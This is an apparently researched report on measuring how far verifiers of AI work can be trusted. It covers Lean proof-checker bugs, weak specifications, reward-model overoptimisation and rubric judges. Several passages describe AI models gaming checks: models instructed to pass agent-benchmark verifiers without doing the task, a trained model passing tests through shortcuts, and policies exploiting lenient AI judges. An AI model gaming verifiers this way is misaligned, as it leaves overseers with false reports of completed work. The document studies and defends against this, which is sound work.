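A theorem can also be wrong because of a definition it relies on. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents to translate a logic textbook into more than 85,000 lines of Lean. When defining one rule for reasoning about "for all" statements, an agent left out two conditions that the textbook requires. Lean accepted the definition, even though the resulting rule allows invalid inferences.

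Nobody noticed the mistake until an agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the failure to the missing conditions. Proving expected consequences is therefore a useful test of a definition, and *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 small test statements partly for this purpose. But such tests don't replace expert review. Feng and colleagues spent about six person-months on the project and directly rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

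### Erdős problem 124

A faithful translation can still lead to a proof of the wrong theorem if the source isn't what its author meant. This may have happened with problem 124, one of many posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

The problem is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, using each power of each base at most once. Each base *d* must be at least 3, and the values of 1/(*d* − 1) must add up to at least 1. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 give the values 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. The available powers are then 1, 3, 9, 27, ...; 1, 4, 16, 64, ...; and 1, 7, 49, 343, ....

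In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, to find a proof in Lean. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that Aristotle had solved a problem that Erdős did pose, though it was the easier of two versions.

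Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now includes both versions of the problem. The easier version allows 1 as a power of every base. The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, excludes 1 and also covers cases that exclude further small powers. It requires that the bases have no common divisor greater than 1.

The easier version follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Suppose a list of whole numbers in increasing order starts with 1, and each number is at most 1 more than the sum of all the earlier ones. Then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. The powers meet this condition, as three steps show:

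1. Put the powers of all the bases in order, and let *x* be any power in the list.
2. For each base *d*, the powers smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
3. Since the values of 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, the smaller powers of all the bases together add up to at least *x* − 1. So *x* is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier numbers.

In the harder version, the list no longer starts with 1, so this argument fails immediately.

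A post quoted on Hacker News says that Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Bloom thinks Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswrote it, but he calls this pure speculation. He also notes that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors overlooked it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as an error in the formal statement. Bloom's account suggests instead that the formal statement matched what Erdős had published, and that any mistake was in the source. The Lean version originally contained an unintended extra assumption, but according to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

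Determining which version of a problem Erdős meant takes someone who knows the subject and its history, and no proof checker could do it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom often had to work out the most sensible version of a problem that Erdős had stated ambiguously.

### Bugs outside the proof

The final step, from proved code to a running program, can fail even when the specification is good. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the data-compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

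*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent looked for faults in lean-zip. The agent fuzzed the program, running it about 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but did find two bugs outside the part the proofs covered.

One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written proofs. This code used the size given in a file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

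The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes of memory. If *n* is the largest number the computer can represent, this sum wraps around to 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space, which can overwrite other parts of memory.

The theorem about compression and decompression also leaves a lot unproved. Taken alone, it would hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas specially crafted files triggered both bugs. The lack of memory errors in the proved code is encouraging, but it probably comes more from Lean's safety features than from this theorem. The AI agent, which didn't know the code had been proved correct, also attributed this to Lean's type system.

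### Scoring the specification separately

A single soundness figure would mislead for a proof-based verifier. Dafny made no logical error on the ladder problem, but it would accept a program that always returns 0. A verifiability score should therefore have separate entries for the checker, the specification, and the software the proof doesn't cover.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) makes a similar division in a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. Bloom selected or reviewed the formal statements, so confidence in them rests on Bloom's judgement. A separate program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the given statement. Confidence in the proofs still rests on software that users have to trust, which the paper lists.

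#### Mathematical statements

For mathematics, the specification entry should give the share of statements that a qualified person found faithful and the size of the audit. AI judges aren't yet a good substitute for human reviewers. Ospanov and colleagues tested an AI translator called Herald on miniF2F. With one attempt per problem, an AI judge approved 49.6% of the translations and human experts approved 55.3%. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the judge approved a translation for 97.5% of the problems, but the experts approved only 62.7%. As with resampling, the extra attempts probably gave the judge more chances to accept a wrong translation.

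AI models can still help experts decide where to look for errors. On 92 problems chosen to test this, GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the errors that Ammanamanchi and colleagues had labelled, although only 24% of its warnings were correct.

Weak statements are easier to prove, so the share of faithful statements in a collection overstates the share of accepted proofs that are of faithful statements. Suppose 3% of the statements in a collection are too weak, and a solver proves 80% of those. If it also proves 70% of the faithful ones, about 3% of its accepted proofs are of weak statements. But if the faithful statements are hard open problems and it proves only 2% of them, about 55% of its accepted proofs are of weak statements.

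An unexpected proof of an open problem is therefore a reason to recheck the statement. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect every such result by hand and report that their regular runs of automatic provers mainly reveal misstatements. Disproofs need the same inspection, because a missing assumption can make a true conjecture false as stated.

#### Program specifications

The way to check a program's specification with the least work is to replace the program with one that returns a default value, such as 0 or an empty list, and see whether the replacement still passes. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, this check alone exposed 69%, using 0.6% of the mutants (altered programs) that DafnyCert's full set of changes would generate. A specification that rejects the replacement may still be weak, because it may accept a program with a subtler fault.

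If the task has only one right answer, the entry should also state whether anyone has proved the specification strong. Indirect measures are less reliable. One tool rates a specification as strong if the proof uses every line of the program, which resembles line coverage in testing. Its ratings correlated at 0.49 with the certified labels, compared with 0.90 for DafnyCert.

A proof of strength can't show whether the specification describes the right function, so it should come with known examples. Checking whether the leap-year specification gives "false" for 1900 would expose the error. If several answers are acceptable, the examples should include more than one of them, to check that the specification allows them.

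#### Software outside the proof

The last entry should list the parts of the running system that the proof assumes or ignores. For lean-zip, these include the archive reader, the compiler and the Lean runtime. Developers can test these parts by ordinary means, and the error rates from those tests belong in this entry rather than the checker's.

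## Exploitability: how often a deliberate search finds a wrong answer that passes

Ordinary testing measures how a verifier handles the wrong answers that people and AI systems happen to produce. An attacker looks for the wrong answers it handles badly. The three leap-year tests described earlier (2023, 2024 and 1996) catch some careless mistakes, but anyone who knows the three years can easily write a wrong function that passes. People use "soundness" for three quantities that need to be kept apart:

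| Quantity | Wrong answers it covers | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false positive rate | Those a stated solver produces while trying to do the task | Audit a sample |
| Attack success rate | Those a stated attacker finds, with stated knowledge and budget | Run the attacker and count its successes |
| Worst-case soundness | All possible ones | Prove a bound |

The false positive rate and the attack success rate also have different denominators. The first is measured over wrong answers and the second over all attempts, including those where the attacker gives up or solves the task honestly, which count as failures.

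### The definition from interactive proofs

Worst-case soundness has an exact definition in the theory of computing. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, studied a prover with unlimited computing power that exchanges messages with a verifier. The verifier has to work quickly, but it can toss coins and keep the results secret. For a statement of length *m*, they required two things, now known as completeness and soundness:

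- If the statement is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover with probability at least 1 − *m*^(−*k*).
- If the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most *m*^(−*k*), whatever prover it faces.

Both must hold for every *k* once the statement is long enough, so the error eventually drops below 1/*m*, 1/*m*², and so on. The probability is taken only over the coin tosses, not over typical provers or typical mistakes. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it works.

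In an example from Vadhan's *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (2007), a prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no information about the choice, so every prover has exactly a 50% chance of being right. A false claim therefore passes 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

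Repetition works here, unlike with a fixed test suite, because the verifier makes a new secret choice each time.

Everyday checks can have the same property. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement picked at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing the problem. After 299 independent random checks, the chance of missing it is below 5%, however cleverly someone hid the conflict. This assumes the organiser carries out each check correctly, and much of the paper is about what happens when people don't.

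A verifier that uses no randomness always gives the same answer the same verdict, so a single wrong answer that passes breaks worst-case soundness completely. Vadhan also describes a weaker version, computational soundness, which only has to hold against provers with realistic computing power. An attack success rate is weaker still, because it covers only the strategies somebody tried rather than every efficient strategy.

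### The Lean kernel bugs

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, had an excellent record on ordinary proofs. According to *Lean4Lean*, a project to verify a Lean checker in Lean itself, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its entire release history. By Lean's own count, contributors had formalised more than 270,000 theorems as of June 2026.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in its kernel. The fault was therefore in the checker itself, unlike the misstated theorems of the previous section, where it was in what the checker was asked to check.

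According to the Lean developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction on 28 July and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. Until then, the bug would have let an attacker prove any theorem. According to Lean (2026), it worked even against comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

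The long record of correct verdicts provided little evidence about this bug. Most of those verdicts accepted valid proofs, which is evidence of completeness. Lean also rejects broken proofs that people submit by accident, but ordinary proofs couldn't trigger the bug because another part of Lean catches the faulty input before it reaches the kernel. The bug therefore added nothing to the ordinary false positive rate, and more honest submissions would not have exposed it. An attacker who knew about it would probably have succeeded close to 100% of the time.

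Six days earlier, Lean had fixed another kernel soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. That bug didn't affect comparator. Lean's release notes of 10 August list five soundness bugs, including these two, and one more possible bug. Two of the five affected comparator users.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof as correct. The security research company found the flaw while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The flaw was in a function outside the kernel that handles pieces of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

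People probably found so many bugs in two months more because they were searching harder than because Lean had changed. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the July fix, suggested that strong AI models able to find such bugs had become available. If so, a verifier's exploitability can rise sharply even when the verifier itself stays the same.

These bugs are little reason to doubt proofs by people who weren't trying to exploit them. An AI system rewarded for every proof Lean accepts is harder to trust, because training reinforces any proof that passes, including one that exploits a bug.

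### What independent checkers add

Several programmers have written their own versions of the kernel. Running a proof through two of them helps because, according to the same Lean talk, a disagreement exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. If each checker wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the invalid proofs that people write by accident, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million.

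That calculation fails against an attacker, who can design a proof to get past both checkers. Kumar's original disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, by exploiting a bug unrelated to the kernel's. The nanoda bug had been public for about a week when someone reported the kernel bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

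The checkers' designs also have to be independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design.

A second checker still makes an attack harder, since the attacker needs two bugs instead of one. Lean's manual recommends using comparator together with external checkers for the highest level of protection against malicious proofs. The July case shows that users also need current versions of all of them.

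Lean also runs a public arena that tests checkers on the same collection of proofs. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries. The official checker rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones, while nine of the other entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Developers of new checkers can use the collection to avoid old mistakes, but a perfect score doesn't establish that a checker rejects every possible invalid proof, because the collection mostly tests for errors that somebody has already thought of.

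### Attacks on agent benchmarks

Verifiers in AI agent benchmarks are much easier to attack than Lean. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a computer's command line. They told three leading models to pass each task's verifier without doing the task, and didn't show them the verifier's code. An AI judge then separated real exploits from honest solutions.

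The models exploited 409 of the 1,860 tasks (22%). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they exploited 47 of 89 (53%). Like Rajan's figure for SWE-bench Verified, these figures count tasks with at least one successful exploit. A different attacker, or one with a larger budget, could exploit more tasks.

#### Three levels of knowledge

Zeng and colleagues then tried to repair the verifiers and measured attacks before and after, under three conditions:

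- **Unhinted:** the attacker gets no hints and can't see the verifier's code.
- **Hinted:** the attacker gets guidance based on publicly documented exploits.
- **Verifier-aware:** the attacker can read the verifier's code but can't edit it.

The repairs began by moving the verifier to a separate environment, which receives only the files it needs to grade. This stops an agent from tampering with the verifier directly. An automated loop then looked for the remaining weaknesses in three steps:

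1. An AI model with access to the verifier's code tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a second AI agent sees the attack and proposes a repair.
3. The repair has to pass a review, accept a set of known honest solutions, and let a fresh agent solve the task honestly. If it does, the loop starts again on the repaired verifier.

On the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks chosen for the main test, the loop used GPT-5.6 Luna and ran for up to 15 rounds. Three stronger models then attacked the results. Claude Opus 5 succeeded most often, and the table shows its success rate across three attempts per task.

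| Claude Opus 5 | Original | After separation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attacks | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Hinted attacks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Verifier-aware attacks | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

How much hardening helps depends heavily on what the attacker knows. It cut the rate of successful exploits by more than four-fifths for unhinted attacks and by about a third for verifier-aware ones. Separation alone did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the code.

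Hints made attacks more successful against the original verifiers but less successful against the repaired ones, probably because the hints pointed the attacker to exploits that no longer worked. An audit that used only a list of known exploits would therefore have made the repaired verifiers look safer than they were.

The relevant row depends on the use. If a benchmark's tests are public, its developers should assume that an attacker can read them. A model in training usually can't read the tests, but it may make many attempts at each task and learn from every verdict, so the unhinted rate probably understates the risk that it finds a wrong answer that passes.

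After hardening, verifier-aware attacks succeeded at least once on 73 of the 102 tasks, and in 88% of attempts on those 73, so few tasks had a success rate near the overall average of 63.1%.

#### What made the repairs work

Like stricter tests, these repairs can block honest solutions. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the checks on proposed repairs, the verifier-aware success rate fell further, to 57.5%, but the honest pass rate dropped to 71.2%. An attack success rate should therefore always be reported with the pass rate for honest solutions.

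The loop worked much better when its attacking model could read the verifier's code. Opus 5's verifier-aware success rate ended at 63.1% when the loop's attacker had that access and 91.2% when it didn't. Repeated rounds also helped. The rate was 83.3% when the researchers first collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made a single repair, with the same checks on the repair. Repeated rounds probably help because blocking one exploit leaves others, which a search of the repaired verifier can find.

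Progress slowed, however. The first two rounds cut the verifier-aware rate from 96.1% to 76.8%, while the last five cut it only from 67.0% to 63.1%. We can't tell from these figures whether many more rounds would bring the rate close to zero or leave it well above zero.

Some developers now attack their verifiers before releasing a benchmark, as happened with *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code. Its verifier gives no reward if the tests fail to finish, so an agent can't pass by preventing them from running.

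### What zero successes can rule out

Across three sets of tasks, Opus 5 initially exploited 295 tasks without hints. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts to exploit 201 of them (68.1%). Three failed attempts are very weak evidence that any one of those tasks is secure.

Suppose that an attacker succeeds with probability *r* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this probability is exactly 5%:

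*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For three attempts, the cube root of 0.05 is 0.368, so the bound is 1 − 0.368, or 63%. (It is close to the 63.1% in the table above only by coincidence.) For larger *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
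| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 201 tasks can't all have the 63% success rate that the bound allows, because all three attempts would fail on only about 5% of such tasks. With a 20% success rate, all three would fail about half the time, so the 201 could easily include many tasks with that rate.

Auditors also can't conclude from the 603 failed attempts on the 201 tasks that the success rate is below 0.5%, because the group includes only tasks where every attempt failed. Similarly, someone who tosses 800 fair coins three times each can expect about 100 of them never to land heads. Auditors can get a fair estimate by running new attempts on the 201 tasks or by using every task in the test. Over all 310 tasks, about 200 of Opus 5's 930 unhinted attempts succeeded after hardening, or 22%.

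#### A bound applies only to the attacker tested

One of the three sets contains 53 tasks from KernelBench, in which agents speed up programs for graphics chips. After hardening, none of Opus 5's 159 unhinted attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the average success rate would be 1.9%. The three attempts at each task are probably not independent, and counting each task once raises the bound to 5.5%. When the same model could read the verifier, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts. More unhinted attempts would not have revealed this higher rate, because the two rates describe different conditions.

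The number of attempts matters as much as what the searcher knows. If *n* attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is the rate at which another *n* attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An audit of 300 attempts can't exclude an exploit that works about 1% of the time, and a training run that makes 300 attempts at the task would probably find it. Auditors who want to clear a task for training therefore need to make many more attempts than the training run will. This is often impractical, which is one reason to prefer a proved bound where one exists.

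Zeng and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 tasks in which their AI judge had confirmed an exploit, and found no mistakes. If those 49 are representative, the same formula implies that up to 6% of the 409 flagged tasks, or about 24, could still be errors. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment for the attack success rates after hardening, so the true rates are higher if it missed some exploits.

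### Can a fixed verifier survive stronger solvers?

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model's abilities grow, so developers must keep improving the verifier along with the model. The paper argues that every verifier is a stand-in for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two.

This is too strong as a universal claim. In Vadhan's example with the two networks, the verifier never changes, and its bound holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. The Qwen Team also appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every program whether it behaves as required. But a verifier can avoid having to decide every case by rejecting any program that comes without a proof, which sacrifices completeness but keeps soundness. The claim is much more plausible for tasks that nobody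 can specify fully, such as fixing a bug the way a project's maintainers would want.

#### A mathematical argument

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a related result. They assume that an agent divides limited effort between several dimensions of quality, and that the evaluation measures only some of them. Let *w* be how much the designer values a dimension, *r* the reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if its weight were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* on a measured dimension and only (1 − λ)*w* on an unmeasured one.

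Suppose there are two dimensions, only one of which is measured, with *w* = 1 for both, *r* = 1 and λ = 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the designer wants effort split equally, but the agent puts 80% into the measured dimension and 20% into the other.

Wang and Huang then argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage falls towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

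The first result follows almost directly from assuming that something goes unmeasured, which is reasonable for most practical tasks but not all. The second depends on assuming that each dimension needs a separate check, but a test of the final outcome can cover many interactions between tools at once. Neither result shows that a given verifier gets worse as a model becomes more capable with the same tools.

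#### Evidence from training and hardening

The Qwen Team's experiments provide more direct evidence. The team trained the model Qwen-Turbo on software tasks, with tests as the verifier. Late in training, the model kept passing the tests, but more and more of its passes came from shortcuts such as looking up an existing fix. In a second run, a monitor read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. The team regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new kind of shortcut to the monitor's list.

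| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed using a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor looked better on the tests alone, which supports the claim that the original tests stopped being a good guide during training. However, the same monitor provided both the training signal and the measurements. The model trained with the monitor had learned to avoid whatever it flags, so 0.56% covers only the shortcuts the monitor recognises, and the true rate may be higher.

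Zeng and colleagues' results fit the second half of the Qwen Team's conclusion, that verifiers need continual improvement. They also show that a model weaker than the solver can make the improvements. Luna cut the verifier-aware success rates of three stronger models by 33 to 43 percentage points. Being able to read the verifier's code and work over many rounds partly made up for its lower ability. But after the loop stopped, the verifiers no longer changed, and the stronger models still broke them in 40% to 63% of verifier-aware attempts.

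Greater ability to exploit a verifier doesn't always lead to more exploitation. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' scores on tests they could use while working and their scores on held-out tests. Nearly all the models did well on the tests they could use. The stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero, apparently because they implemented the intended behavior instead of fitting their code to individual tests. Zeng and colleagues told their models to cheat, so their rates measure what models can do, while the gap in *SpecBench* is closer to what models do when asked to complete the task.

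Training could close the gap between the two, since it rewards a model for any exploit it finds by chance. The most direct test would be to train a model on hardened verifiers while the hardening continues, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work. Until someone runs that experiment, an attack success rate is best treated as accurate only for the time it was measured.

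## Learned reward models and AI judges

Learned reward models and AI judges predict how people would rate an answer, whereas a test suite applies the same written rule to every answer. These predictions are most reliable on answers that resemble those the models learned from.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) describes an example in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and gives its advice in bullet points, while the other lectures on the biology of anxiety. An AI judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives the bullet points as its reason. If sympathetic replies usually have bullet points, this judge will agree with people most of the time. But a model trained on its verdicts could learn to add bullet points and leave out the sympathy.

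### Three ways to measure a learned verifier

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found that researchers measure them in three ways:

- Agreement with reference judgments, usually by people, on a fixed set of attempts.
- The quality of the policy (the model under training) that results from training on the verifier's scores.
- Behaviour under search, which means how the verifier scores attempts that somebody constructed to score highly without succeeding.

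Agreement is the easiest to measure, but an agreement rate applies only to the kind of attempt it was measured on. In one case that Wan and colleagues cite, a verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video of robots and computer-generated video of the same tasks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises the same problem for language models. During training, the verifier scores only the current model's own answers, which may be very different from those in a benchmark.

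Lai and colleagues compared two AI judges whose agreement rates were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, RRM-32B picked the better answer in 88.5% of comparisons and Qwen3-14B in 87.9%. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, separately on each judge's verdicts. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B became much worse on tests of science, coding and other skills, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

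The judges' explanations may show why. When RRM-32B picked the better answer on RewardBench 2, its explanation failed to match a reference explanation 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers only two judges, and another AI model both wrote the reference explanations and did the matching.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a good score on its benchmark is necessary for successful training but doesn't guarantee it. It finds that the score is a better guide for choosing a reward model to pick the best of several answers.

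### Selecting the top score

Picking the highest-scoring of N answers is a simple form of search, and it shows how a verifier can have a high agreement rate and still fail under search. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers, half of which are right:

| Score | Answers | Right answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| High | 490 | 441 | 90% |
| Low | 500 | 55 | 11% |

If a high or very high score counts as acceptance, the judge gives the correct verdict on 890 of the 1,000 answers, an agreement rate of 89%. The ten highest-scoring answers barely affect this rate.

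If a user draws N answers like these and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random, the kept answer is right 50% of the time when N is 1 and 85% when N is 5. With 100 answers, there is only a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none scores very high, so accuracy falls to about 0.37 × 90% + 0.63 × 40% = 58%. With 1,000 answers, it falls to 40%. If the user instead kept a random accepted answer, accuracy would level off at 89%, as in the earlier formula for resampling.

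The limit is the precision at the very top of the scale, here 40%, as it is with ever stricter thresholds. An audit of a scoring verifier should therefore include extra answers from the top of the scale, since a random sample will contain few of them.

The same scorer can do well on one set of questions and badly on another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when AI judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% achieved with a single judge call per answer.

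Learned reward models are particularly weak on hard problems. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) found that most of the models tested on such problems barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Bae also studied dividing a fixed number of attempts among many problems, with more going to the promising ones. With a reliable verifier and a related model's past results, this raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain almost disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers.

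### Why calibration fails during training

Training can do more damage than selection because it can make rare answers common. Suppose the answers with very high scores in the example all open with a confident summary, and training teaches the model to write every answer that way. If 40% of these answers are still right, the judge will accept them all, and its agreement rate will fall from 89% to 40% even though the judge hasn't changed.

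A score is calibrated if it matches the observed success rate, so that 90% of answers scored 0.9 are right. Developers calibrate a verifier on answers whose correctness they know, and the calibration holds only if later answers come from the same distribution. In the example, an accepted answer was 89% likely to be right before training and 40% likely afterwards. Recalibrating would correct the figure, but the next round of training would change the answers again. Wan and colleagues note that some methods recalibrate continuously, but these guarantee accuracy only in the long run.

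### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

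They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. When they kept the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

gold gain = *d* × (α − β*d*),

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the peak comes at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the gain was *d* × (α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

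Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. The gold score peaked at nearly the same distance whether the language model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score raises true quality by a constant share of the increase:

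share = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even after it stops helping.

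*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for the stage at which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Even before that stage, the proxy can greatly overstate the improvement.

### Recent measurements with rubrics

Many developers now train models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each question. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Explicit criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but the judge can still be wrong about any of them.

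In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In each field, one run used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models.

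| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28% throughout |

By the end of the medical training run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was probably undeserved. This was partly predictable from the initial agreement rates, but they suggested a smaller difference between the judges than emerged in training. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

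A separate test suggests that the damage was real. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its improvement. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker judge to a similar extent. Each result comes from a single training run.

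*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern using Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge not used in training. On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

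A constant bias in either judge can't explain this. If one judge is always ten points stricter, its curve will be ten points lower but have the same shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge could still have become less accurate as the model's style changed. To rule this out, people would need to grade answers from several stages of training.

They also tried leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always earned a reward. On science questions, this reduced the fall from about 22 points to between 16 and 18. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test bed for studying such shortcuts. It gives the judge known biases, so researchers know in advance what a model could exploit.

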